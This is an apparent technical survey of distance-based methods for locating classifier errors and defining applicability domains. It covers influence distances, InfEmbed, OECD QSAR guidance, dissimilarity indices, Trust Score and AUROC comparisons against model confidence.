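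The disadvantage of measuring distance in the classifier's embedding is that the classifier may have learned to treat different inputs as the same. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a form of this called feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same places in the embedding as familiar ones. The same can happen to two familiar groups. If a classifier merges huskies and wolves completely and calls them all "husky", and 95 of the 100 labelled inputs at that place are huskies, the estimated local error rate is 5% for all 100. The true rate is 0% for the huskies and 100% for the wolves, and changing the number of neighbours, k, can't separate them.

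High test accuracy doesn't rule out collapsed embeddings. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two networks on a toy task with two crescent-shaped classes. Both reached about 99% test accuracy, but one gave the two classes strongly correlated embeddings.

One remedy is to train the network so that distances in the embedding stay in proportion to distances between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) states the condition as

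L₁ · d_X(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d_X(x, x′),

with 0 < L₁ < L₂. The lower bound prevents the network from merging distinct inputs, and the upper bound prevents it from pulling similar inputs far apart. The difficulty is d_X, a distance between the raw inputs that somebody has to choose first. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that this choice can be hard for high-dimensional data. With pixel distance as d_X, for example, the bounds would force the network to keep a shifted picture away from the original.

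A developer can also test for collapse directly. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests withholding part of the training data, retraining the network, and checking whether it maps the withheld inputs to the same place as the others. This detects only the kinds of collapse that the developer thought to test for.

The alternative is an embedding from a separate, general-purpose model. The formula is the same, with g(x) from that model replacing h(x). *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) follows common practice and uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, for images, and BERT, a language model, for text. A model trained on many captioned pictures of wolves and huskies may well embed the two animals far apart even if the classifier doesn't.

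A general-purpose embedding also records many features irrelevant to the task. According to *HiBug2* (2025), embedding spaces such as CLIP's are entangled, which makes it hard to group inputs by the attributes that matter for a task. Misclassified images of wolves in snow may then lie near correctly classified images of other snowy scenes. The embedding can also leave out details that the classifier uses, such as a faint scanner mark. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) adds that CLIP may not suit domains very different from its training data, or inputs such as audio and graphs.

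*CB-SLICE* (2026) instead treats two errors as close if they have similar scores on concepts a person can name. The scores come from a classifier that first scores the concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. This makes it easy to see why two errors are close, but errors that share a cause not on the list of concepts can remain scattered.

### Distances built from influence

Two inputs can look different and still be misclassified for the same reason. *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors* (Kabra, Robie and Branson, 2015) gives the example of a detector that labels a ceiling fan as a chair. The training examples that most influenced this otherwise puzzling mistake are chairs with fan-shaped bases.

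They define the influence of a training example x′ on an input x by imagining two rounds of training, one with x′ labelled positive and one with x′ labelled negative. The influence J is the difference between the resulting predictions for x. Retraining for every example would take too long, so they look for a distance that approximates J. They take the set V of all classifiers that fit the training data about equally well and define

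D(x, x′) = the share of classifiers in V that give x and x′ different answers.

If about half of V labels x′ positive, D is approximately (1 − J)/2. A distance near 0 then means that changing the label of x′ would change the prediction for x. The assumption of an even split holds best for training examples near the boundary between the classes.

Their practical version is for boosting, a method that adds up the weighted votes of many simple rules. Each rule hⱼ might test whether one feature is above a threshold, and αⱼ is its weight. The distance is the total weight of the rules on which two inputs differ:

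D(x, x′) = Σⱼ αⱼ · [hⱼ(x) ≠ hⱼ(x′)],

where the bracket is 1 if the rule gives different answers and 0 otherwise. Their FastBoot variant keeps several of the best rules from each round of training instead of one, which gives a larger pool of rules to compare.

Kabra and colleagues tested the distances on 12 classifiers of fruit-fly behaviour, each with 5,000 to 21,000 features. For each behaviour, they estimated the actual influence for 866,400 pairs of inputs and measured how often an influential pair was closer than a pair without influence, which would be 50% by chance. FastBoot averaged 89.8%, and the same distance computed from an ordinary boosted classifier averaged 89.6%. The sum of standardized feature differences reached only 72.3%, probably because many features were irrelevant to the behaviour.

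They then took misclassified inputs, changed the labels of the 25 closest training examples of the opposite class, and retrained. On a scale where 1 is a high-confidence score, the median improvement ranged across behaviours from 0.23 to 0.77 with FastBoot, from 0.17 to 0.58 with standardized feature differences, and from 0.06 to 0.23 with random examples. FastBoot gave the largest improvement on all 12 behaviours, though on some the difference was slight.

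These tests show that the distance finds influential examples, but the direct evidence that it puts similar failures together is limited to a few cases. A classifier that detects flies righting themselves had wrongly marked 171 training examples as positive, and the largest cluster of these under the new distance had 27 members. None of the 21,000 features could separate this cluster from the ten nearest true positives with fewer than eight mistakes, so the features lacked something needed to tell them apart. In photographs of insects, selected errors and their nearest neighbours shared a background, which suggests that the classifier relied on habitat.

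The rule-based distance doesn't require the correct answer for either input, so it can be used to place new inputs on an error map. But like the classifier's own embedding, it can fail to separate inputs whose correct answers differ, because two inputs that agree on every rule are at distance 0.

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Leo Breiman proposed measuring the similarity of two inputs by counting the trees in which they end up in the same leaf, the final group to which a tree assigns an input. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, use a related similarity for boosted trees. It adds 1/n² for each shared leaf, where n is the number of training examples in the leaf, so sharing a small leaf raises the similarity much more than sharing a large one. They also found that removing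 one training example at a time and retraining, often regarded as the gold standard, was poor at finding the most influential set of examples. That is a reason not to define an input's neighbours by such retraining, even when there is enough compute to do it.

For neural networks, Wang and colleagues built InfEmbed, which groups inputs that are "wrong for the same reason". It estimates the influence of a training example z′ on a test example z as

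I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The loss L measures how wrong the network's output is. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which an example would push the network's parameters, and H describes how the loss curves around their current values. InfEmbed compresses this gradient and curvature information into a short list μ(z) of usually 100 numbers, such that μ(z′)·μ(z) equals the estimated influence. Two test examples with similar lists depend on the training data in similar ways, so InfEmbed clusters test examples by the distance ‖μ(z₁) − μ(z₂)‖.

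The formula is easiest to understand for the network's last layer alone. The similarity of two examples is then

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × h(x)·h(x′),

where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the predicted probabilities. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for two pictures of cats. The first factor is 1.62. It falls to 0.18 if the network instead recognizes one of the cats with probability 0.9, and it is −1.62 for a cat mistaken for a dog and a dog mistaken for a cat. The distance therefore separates errors from correct answers, and separates errors in opposite directions.

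Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on 1,235 networks with deliberately planted faults. They compared it with Domino, an earlier method that uses CLIP embeddings, by the share of the top ten inputs in a discovered group that really belonged to the faulty group:

| Inputs | Method | Rare examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
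| | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medical time series | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine settings. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, a method based on the network's last layer. But 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

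It also found groups few people would have guessed. One group of ImageNet errors mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training examples that most harmed predictions on this group all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In a collection of news articles, nine clusters held 452 articles on which the classifier was 3% accurate, and these accounted for over 90% of its errors. In one cluster, the classifier had labelled 45 business articles "world", perhaps because they named countries.

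InfEmbed uses the correct answers to compute its distances, which makes the 3% figure less impressive than it looks. It also means InfEmbed can't place a new input whose answer is unknown, so it doesn't give a local error rate for new inputs. It can sort errors by cause after someone has found them.

Later work has extended the approach and cast doubt on the influence estimates behind it. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, describe DeMix, a 2026 method that represents each training example by its influence on many validation predictions to identify faulty examples and the type of fault. They also cite earlier studies that found substantial gaps between influence estimates for neural networks and the results of retraining. Their own work addresses groups of training examples, whose estimated influences can cancel when added up. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based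 Data Attribution?* (2026) studies methods that follow each example's effect through training, and finds that one type of error in these methods depends on the learning rate and the number of steps followed. A cluster of errors with similar influence estimates therefore suggests, but does not prove, a shared cause, which a developer can confirm by correcting the suspected training examples and retraining.

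### A test for any distance

A developer can check whether a distance puts errors near other errors with nothing more than a labelled evaluation set:

1. For each input that the classifier got wrong, find its k nearest neighbours among the other evaluation inputs.
2. Compute the share of errors among all these neighbours and compare it with the overall error rate.
3. Shuffle the right/wrong marks among the inputs, keeping the number of errors the same, and compute the share again. Repeat this 999 times.
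4. Count the shuffles that give a share at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is a p-value, the probability of a share this high if errors had no connection with distance.

In an invented set of 2,000 inputs with 160 errors and k = 10, the errors have 1,600 neighbours in total. If 288 of these are also errors, the share is 18%, against an overall error rate of 8%. If the shuffled shares average 8% and never exceed 11%, the p-value is 0.001 and the distance clearly carries information about errors. A share of 9% could easily arise by chance.

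The test is valid only if the distance doesn't depend on the correct labels of the evaluation inputs. InfEmbed's distance does depend on them, so it would pass almost automatically. Near-duplicates also make a distance look better than it is, because neighbouring frames of a video tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. Ignoring neighbours from the same video, and shuffling the correct/incorrect marks by whole video instead of by frame, fixes this.

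A distance can also pass just because the classifier is worse on some classes than on others. If most errors occur when it predicts "cat", any distance that keeps those inputs together will do well. Shuffling the marks only among inputs with the same predicted class shows whether the distance adds information beyond the predicted class.

To choose between distances, a developer can run the test with the same k for each and prefer the one that gives the highest share of errors among the k nearest neighbours of errors. This share will be somewhat too high if it is measured on the same inputs used to choose the distance, so the final figure should come from a second set of labelled inputs. Because the share is an average over all errors, one large region of errors can make it high even if the distance scatters the errors from several smaller regions.

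## How is a limit drawn around the inputs to which measured accuracy applies?

Every input has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If a developer looks up a metal compound on an error map built from organic molecules, the calculation still gives a local error rate, but that rate describes organic molecules. Overall accuracy likewise describes only inputs like those in the evaluation set. Chemists, materials scientists and environmental mappers therefore often publish a model with a statement of which inputs people may use it on. Chemists call these inputs the model's applicability domain, and they are similar enough to the training data for users to assume that the measured accuracy applies.

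### Why chemical regulators ask for a limit

A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators can use such predictions for chemicals that nobody has tested. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list what should accompany a model: a clearly defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The notes justify the domain by describing QSARs as "reductionist models", which can give reliable predictions only for some structures, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action. For example, two chemicals can be toxic to fish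 through different mechanisms, and a model built on one mechanism may fail on the other.

In later guidance, the OECD (2007) concludes that a wrong prediction for a chemical outside the domain doesn't make a model invalid, and that even a valid model may not work for every chemical a regulator has to assess. Regulators can find the gaps by comparing a model's domain with the chemicals they regulate.

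The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) defines a model's domain as the range of structures and responses in which it predicts "with a given reliability". The framework leaves open how to draw the limit, but developers should measure performance inside it, and a narrower domain generally gives better performance. If a classifier is right on 90% of one half of its test chemicals and 70% of the other half, its developer can publish it as 80% accurate with a wide domain or 90% accurate with a narrow one. Readers therefore need to know the domain to interpret either figure.

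Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, an assessor should normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the model's domain. For a substance inside it, the assessor still has to judge whether the individual prediction is reliable, because a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. Part of that judgement is checking how well the model predicts similar substances with known answers, preferably ones not in its training data. This is the neighbourhood estimate of the local error rate, made by expert judgement or by software. The framework's second edition, published in 2024, adds a format for reporting results that combine several predictions. Some recent safety assessments discard predictions outside each model's domain before combining the rest.

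### The area of applicability

The simplest limit is a range for each attribute, from the lowest to the highest value in the training data. These ranges don't exclude unusual combinations of values. If the training data contain cold dry places and warm wet places, a cold wet place is within both ranges but resembles none of the training places. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points, excludes some of these combinations but can still include large empty areas, such as the middle of a ring of training points.

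Environmental mappers have this problem when they train models on limited field samples and then predict values for whole continents. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) propose a limit based on distance. They define the area of applicability as the area where the model's cross-validation error applies on average. In cross-validation, the developer divides the training data into folds and measures the error on each fold with a model trained on the others.

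Their method has five steps:

1. Subtract each predictor's mean and standardize it.
2. Multiply the result by the predictor's importance to the model, measured by shuffling its values.
3. Find the distance from the new input x to the nearest training sample.
4. Divide this by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training samples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the same index for every training sample, using its nearest neighbour from a different fold. The threshold is the value that 95% of these indices do not exceed.

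As a formula, the index is

DI(x) = minᵢ d(x, xᵢ) / d̄,

where d is the Euclidean distance between the scaled and weighted predictors.

The index is 0 when x matches a training sample exactly, and above 1 when the nearest training sample is farther from x than two training samples typically are from each other.

An invented model has five training sites, A to E, and two predictors. Temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C and an importance of 2, and rainfall has a standard deviation of 200 mm and an importance of 1. The average distance between training sites is 2.99. Each site is its own fold.

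| Site | Temperature (°C) | Rainfall (mm) | Scaled and weighted | Distance to nearest training site | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 600 | (−2, −1) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 8 | 1,000 | (−2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 10 | 800 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 0.75 |
| D | 12 | 600 | (2, −1) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| E | 12 | 1,000 | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| New site P | 13 | 900 | (3, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| New site Q | 10 | 1,200 | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
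| New site R | 14 | 800 | (4, 0) | 2.24 | 0.75 |
| New site S | 16 | 800 | (6, 0) | 4.12 | 1.38 |

The usual interpolation puts the threshold at 0.73, between the two values that occur among the training sites. P and Q are inside the area, R is just outside and S is far outside. Q and R are each two standard deviations from the average in one predictor, but for R that predictor is temperature, which has more influence on the model's predictions.

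How samples are assigned to folds matters because samples often come in clusters. If someone took ten samples within a few metres of each training site and assigned them to folds at random, almost every sample would have a near-duplicate in another fold, so the cross-validation error and the threshold would both be very low. Leaving out whole sites instead gives a higher error that applies to a larger area. Meyer and Pebesma simulated this with 500 samples in 50 clusters, using root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021 and the true error inside the resulting area was 0.024. When they left out whole clusters, the errors were 0.039 and 0.043, and the area was considerably larger.

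To find a suitable threshold, they invented 81 environmental variables for Europe, calculated from real climate data, so they knew the true values everywhere. They trained 972 random forests on samples of 25 to 100 places and tried several thresholds. With the 95% threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, but the error outside was considerably higher. In one simulation, the variable ranged from 0 to 1 and the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that only about 4% of the map lay outside the area, so the overall error barely reflected the model's large errors there.

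The match inside the area is close partly because Meyer and Pebesma chose the threshold that gave the best match in these same simulations. They recommend that threshold with reservations for other kinds of data. The simulations also favoured the method because the climate data fully determined the predicted variable, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error where the predictors explain the outcome poorly.

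Some choices, such as replacing rainfall with its logarithm, leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but change the distances between inputs, and therefore the limit. The index uses only the distance to the nearest training sample, so an input close to one isolated sample gets the same value as an input equally close to dozens.

All these results concern numerical predictions. The same steps work for a classifier if the error rate replaces the root mean squared error, but the simulations don't show that the 95% threshold would suit a classifier.

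### From a yes/no limit to a graded map

A threshold treats an input just inside the limit as safe and one just outside it as unknown, although the two may be almost identical. With a labelled evaluation set, a developer can keep the index itself and estimate the error rate at each level of dissimilarity. The figures below are for an invented classifier with 2,000 labelled inputs and an overall error rate of 8%:

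| Dissimilarity index | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 54 | 9% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Above 1 | 40 | 14 | 35% |

A user can now choose a limit to suit how serious an error would be. But all inputs with the same index get the same estimate, wherever they lie. Suppose 50 of the 1,200 inputs in the top row belong to one region, and the classifier is wrong on 30 of those 50. The table gives this region an error rate of 5%, when the true figure is about 60%. To show such a region, the map must also use the errors near each point.

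Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, developed a method of this kind for chemical classifiers, which they call the reliability-density neighbourhood. They draw a circle, or its equivalent in many dimensions, around each training compound. Its radius is

radiusᵢ = Dᵢ × (1 − STDᵢ) × agreementᵢ.

Dᵢ is the average distance from compound i to the training compounds near it, and compounds in very sparse areas get a small value. The other two factors come from ten decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data. STDᵢ is the standard deviation of their predictions for the compound, so 1 − STDᵢ measures precision. The agreement is the share of the ten predictions that are correct, which measures bias. The circle keeps 98% of its radius when the STD is 0.01 and the agreement is 0.99, but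 only 10.5% when the STD is 0.70 and the agreement is 0.35.

Precision alone is not enough because all ten trees can make the same mistake. Their predictions for pemirolast, for example, hardly differed but were consistently wrong.

Aniceto and colleagues then enlarge all the circles in steps and record when each new compound first falls inside one. Compounds that enter early are close to training compounds that the classifier handles well. The order of entry ranks the new compounds, and a user can decide how far down the ranking to trust the predictions.

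The method was developed on a decision tree that predicts whether P-glycoprotein, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells, acts on a compound. The tree was 69.1% accurate on one of two sets of compounds outside its training data. When the circles were drawn by density alone, using the tree's own attributes, even the smallest covered 91.8% of this set and accuracy inside them was 68.5%, so the limit excluded few compounds and did not improve accuracy. With the corrected radii, smaller steps and 20 attributes chosen for the purpose, accuracy was 74% among the first 23% of compounds to enter the circles. After about 70% had entered, new entrants were much more likely to be misclassified.

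The choice of attributes made a clear difference. Meyer and Pebesma found that weighting predictors by their importance to the model raised the correlation between dissimilarity and error from 0.62 to 0.71. For the decision tree, however, the attributes best for classifying compounds were poor for locating its errors. This may be because some errors come from differences that the tree ignores.

Accuracy also dipped after about 15% of compounds had entered, which Aniceto and colleagues interpret as a sign of a sparse region where the tree is unreliable. The dip came from four compounds, three of which the tree misclassified. The Wilson interval for three errors in four runs from 30% to 95%, which includes the tree's overall error rate of about 31%. A similar dip in the other external set is better evidence of such a region than these four compounds alone.

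They then tested the method on two neural networks that other researchers had trained. One predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, and the other predicts whether it inhibits enzymes that break down drugs. They split each network's external compounds into two sets, with about 1,090 in each set for the mutation network and about 1,870 in each for the enzyme network. In all four sets, accuracy fell smoothly as the circles grew, and the two curves for each network had similar shapes. These results, which concern classes, suggest that the ranking carries over to new compounds from the same source.

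### Setting the limit from density and errors

Aniceto and colleagues also tried density over the whole input space and found that its relation to accuracy differed between external sets. But they had reduced each compound to a single summary number before measuring density, which discards most of the information about where it lies. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, estimate density from all the attributes. They centre a kernel on every training point and use the sum of the kernels as the density. The dissimilarity of a new input is

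d(x) = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any training point).

It is 0 where training data are densest and 1 where there are none within reach of a kernel.

The cutoff on d is set from errors on held-out data. A held-out input is labelled in-domain if the model's error on it is smaller than the typical error from always predicting the average value, and out-of-domain otherwise. The chosen cutoff is the one that best reproduces these labels according to F1, which combines precision and recall. Some of the held-out inputs must be unlike the training data, so the data is grouped into clusters and whole clusters are also left out.

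They tested the method on five data sets, four from materials science and one artificial, with four types of model for each. All 20 combinations involved numerical predictions. F1 was at least 0.7 in 18 of them, but this sounds better than it is, as a few of the results show:

| Data set | Model | Inputs truly in-domain | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Support vector machines | 64% | 99% | 91% |
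| Diffusion in metals | Random forest | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Steel strength | Random forest | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | Neural networks | 57% | 57% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the cutoff removed most of the bad predictions and kept most of the good ones. In the last two, it accepted practically every input, so precision was no better than without a cutoff. The same happened in seven of the 20 combinations. F1 can still be high in such cases, because a cutoff that accepts everything scores well when most inputs are good. The random forest for steel strength had an F1 of 0.78 for this reason. In all 20 combinations, ranking inputs by dissimilarity was better than a naive guess, so dissimilarity carried some information.

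The best cutoff was at least 0.99 in every combination. A dissimilarity of 1 means that no training point lies within the kernel's reach, so the finished rule often just checks whether any training point is close enough. Meyer and Pebesma use nearly the same test, although Schultz and colleagues give every standardized attribute equal weight.

Results were much better for groups than for individual inputs. Schultz and colleagues sorted the held-out inputs by dissimilarity into ten groups and labelled each group by its typical error. The cutoff then separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations. Averaging removes much of the random variation in individual errors. However, ten groups are few, and Schultz and colleagues warn that choosing the cutoff on the same groups can overfit.

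The method works best for separating usable predictions from very bad ones. On the artificial data with a random forest, precision was 93% when an in-domain prediction only had to beat the average value. Precision fell to 19% when the tolerated error was a hundredth of that, because good and bad predictions then lay in the same places. Performance also depends on the number of attributes. In one test, F1 was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 attributes than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

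### Accurate far away, wrong nearby

The main objection to any limit based on distance is that some classifiers are accurate far from their training data and inaccurate close to it. Aniceto and colleagues looked for compounds that followed a branch of the P-glycoprotein tree but lay outside the range of the training compounds on that branch. For example, if a branch takes every compound lighter than 100 units and its training compounds weigh 70 to 100, a compound that weighs 50 is out of range. The tree was right on 72.6% of the 62 compounds outside the range and 67.7% of those inside it. With so few compounds outside the range, this difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the tree was less accurate there. Guérin and colleagues' photographs of the cat and the frog illustrate both parts of the objection.

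Defenders of applicability domains can reply that the limit marks where someone has measured accuracy, not where the model will be right. Meyer and Pebesma accept that a very dissimilar place need not have a high error, but recommend leaving it out because nobody knows how well the model does there. The OECD's position that a failure outside the domain doesn't invalidate the model rests on the same distinction.

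This reply works for a limit that comes from cross-validation, but it also implies that such a limit guarantees little. The measured accuracy applies inside the limit only as an average, so the domain can contain error regions, and that average can change if new inputs fall mostly in those regions. Distances between inputs also cannot reveal that the correct answers have changed. Schultz and colleagues cannot give this reply, because they define the domain by the size of the errors. Their limit predicts where the model does well, so a good prediction outside it or a bad one inside it counts as a mistake in the limit.

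A developer who needs to use a classifier beyond its limit can label some inputs there. If the classifier is wrong on 8 of 100 inputs drawn at random from beyond the limit, its error rate there is probably between 4% and 15%. The OECD framework allows good results on newly tested substances to support a prediction for a similar substance, even one formally outside the domain.

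## Does distance reveal errors that the classifier's own confidence misses?

A classifier produces a confidence score with every answer using almost no extra computation, while measuring distances requires stored inputs, an embedding and a search for neighbours. Distance is worth measuring only if it reveals errors that the classifier made with high confidence. To test this, researchers rank labelled test inputs by each score and measure how well each ranking separates wrong answers from right ones.

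### Measuring a ranking

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a score that puts every wrong answer below every right one gives 1. The 97% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for handwritten digits is an AUROC of 0.97.

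In practice, a user often accepts the most trustworthy answers and sends the other inputs to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the user accepts more of the ranking. Here are two invented rankings of the same eight inputs, two of which the classifier got wrong:

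| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Ranking A: latest input | Ranking A: risk | Ranking B: latest input | Ranking B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | wrong | 33% | right | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | right | 25% | wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 62.5% | right | 20% | right | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | right | 17% | wrong | 33% |
| 7 | 87.5% | wrong | 29% | right | 29% |
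| 8 | 100% | right | 25% | right | 25% |

Two wrong and six right answers form 12 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In ranking A, one error ranks below two right answers and the other below five, so seven pairs are in the correct order and AUROC is 7/12, or 0.58. Ranking B has the same AUROC because its errors rank below three and four right answers. But a user who accepts the top three answers gets one error with ranking A and none with ranking B.

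The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the risk column, so lower is better. It is 18.6% for ranking A and 16.5% for ranking B. Even a perfect ranking, with both errors at the bottom, would have an AURC of 4.9%. Subtracting this minimum gives the excess AURC, which allows a fairer comparison between classifiers with different accuracies.

### Scores that use distance

The best-known distance score is the Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). It is

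ξ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog", but the nearest stored dog is at distance 4 and the nearest stored cat is at distance 2. The Trust Score is 2/4 = 0.5. Any score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen a different label. Before measuring distances, the method can remove the samples in the sparsest regions of each class, so that outliers have less influence.

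Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. This doesn't mean the classifier is probably right, because even the best possible classifier can often be wrong where the input doesn't determine the answer.

In experiments on five small benchmark data sets with three kinds of classifier, the Trust Score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did. On a set of digits, its advantage shrank as a neural network trained for longer and became more accurate. With more accurate networks on larger image collections, it offered little or no improvement, and the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was essentially negative.

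Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, replace the fixed formula with a learned one, called neighbourhood aggregation. For each class, their method finds the K nearest training samples and converts each distance d to a similarity, exp(−d). A small neural network takes all these similarities, together with the classifier's probabilities, and learns from labelled validation data to predict the correct class. Its output for the class that the classifier chose is the score. Some of the AUROC results are as follows:

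| Data set | Classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | Neighbourhood aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letter recognition | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Credit card default | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Credit card default | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

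On the letters, the Trust Score was much better than confidence at finding errors for logistic regression but worse for a neural network. Logistic regression separates classes with flat boundaries, so the neighbours probably contain information that it could not use, while the neural network had already used much of that information. On credit card defaults, the Trust Score was worse than confidence for both classifiers, perhaps because people with similar records often behave differently.

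Neighbourhood aggregation has an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the plain confidence score, it learns from validation labels. But Xiong and colleagues also trained a version on the classifier's probabilities alone, and the full method did better on all seven tabular data sets in this test, so including the neighbours did help.

Another approach measures how densely the training samples surround an input. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, use networks whose units are either on or off for a given input. Two inputs are close if few units in the last such layer are on for one and off for the other. The score for an input x is

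R(x) + (1/P(x)) · √(log(2/δ) / 2N).

Here R(x) is the network's error on the N training samples, with closer samples weighted more heavily, and P(x) is the density of training samples around x. The score rises when nearby training samples are few or often misclassified. With probability 1 − δ, the score is an upper bound on a smoothed error rate, but Ji and colleagues note that the bound is loose and use it only to rank inputs. Since a network makes few errors on its training data, most of the differences in score between inputs probably come from P(x).

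They compared this score with the highest class probability and with entropy, another confidence measure:

H(x) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability.

The density score detected misclassified CIFAR-10 test images about as well as the two confidence measures, entropy and the highest probability. With one network, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.914 for entropy and 0.898 for the highest probability. With another network, the figures were 0.889, 0.890 and 0.895, respectively. The density score was better at recognizing unfamiliar images, in this case photographs of house numbers from a different collection. With the second network, its AUROC on this task was 0.915, compared with 0.858 for both confidence measures.

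A developer with a labelled evaluation set can also compare an input's distance to stored successes with its distance to stored failures:

q(x) = (distance to the nearest correctly classified input) / (distance to the nearest misclassified input).

If q(x) is above 1, the nearest stored input is an error, so the nearest-neighbour estimate of the local error rate with k = 1 is 100%. The ratio also shows how much closer or farther the nearest error is than the nearest success. However, it depends on how common errors are overall, and they are usually rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 stored inputs are errors, scattered evenly among the rest. In two dimensions, the nearest success will typically be about 3.4 times closer than the nearest error. A developer should therefore use q(x) to rank inputs, or set the cutoff on separate labelled data, instead of using 1 as the cutoff by default.

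### Evidence against distance

Chemists faced this question when they looked for scores to define applicability domains. In *Efficiency of Different Measures for Defining the Applicability Domain of Classification Models* (2017), Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues tested six classification techniques on ten data sets. The alternative scores never separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones better than the classifiers' own class probabilities did, and usually did worse.

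Results on images are similar. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, cite a 2023 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues as evidence that no score computed from a network's raw class outputs consistently beats the highest probability. They also tested scores based on distance. For three large image networks on altered or unusual pictures, the highest probability had an average AUROC of 0.854, 0.853 and 0.832, compared with 0.826, 0.836 and 0.807 for the Trust Score. Distance to the nearest training images of any class averaged 0.494 on the first network, slightly worse than random.

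These results show that distance alone is usually worse than confidence, but it could still help in combination. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 92.92% accurate. The distance score standardizes each of the 512 numbers in the network's embedding and measures how far an image is from the average of correctly classified images in its predicted class. A logistic regression then combines distance with the highest probability and entropy. The results on 10,000 test images, 708 of which the network misclassified, were as follows:

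| Score | AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 |
| Highest probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

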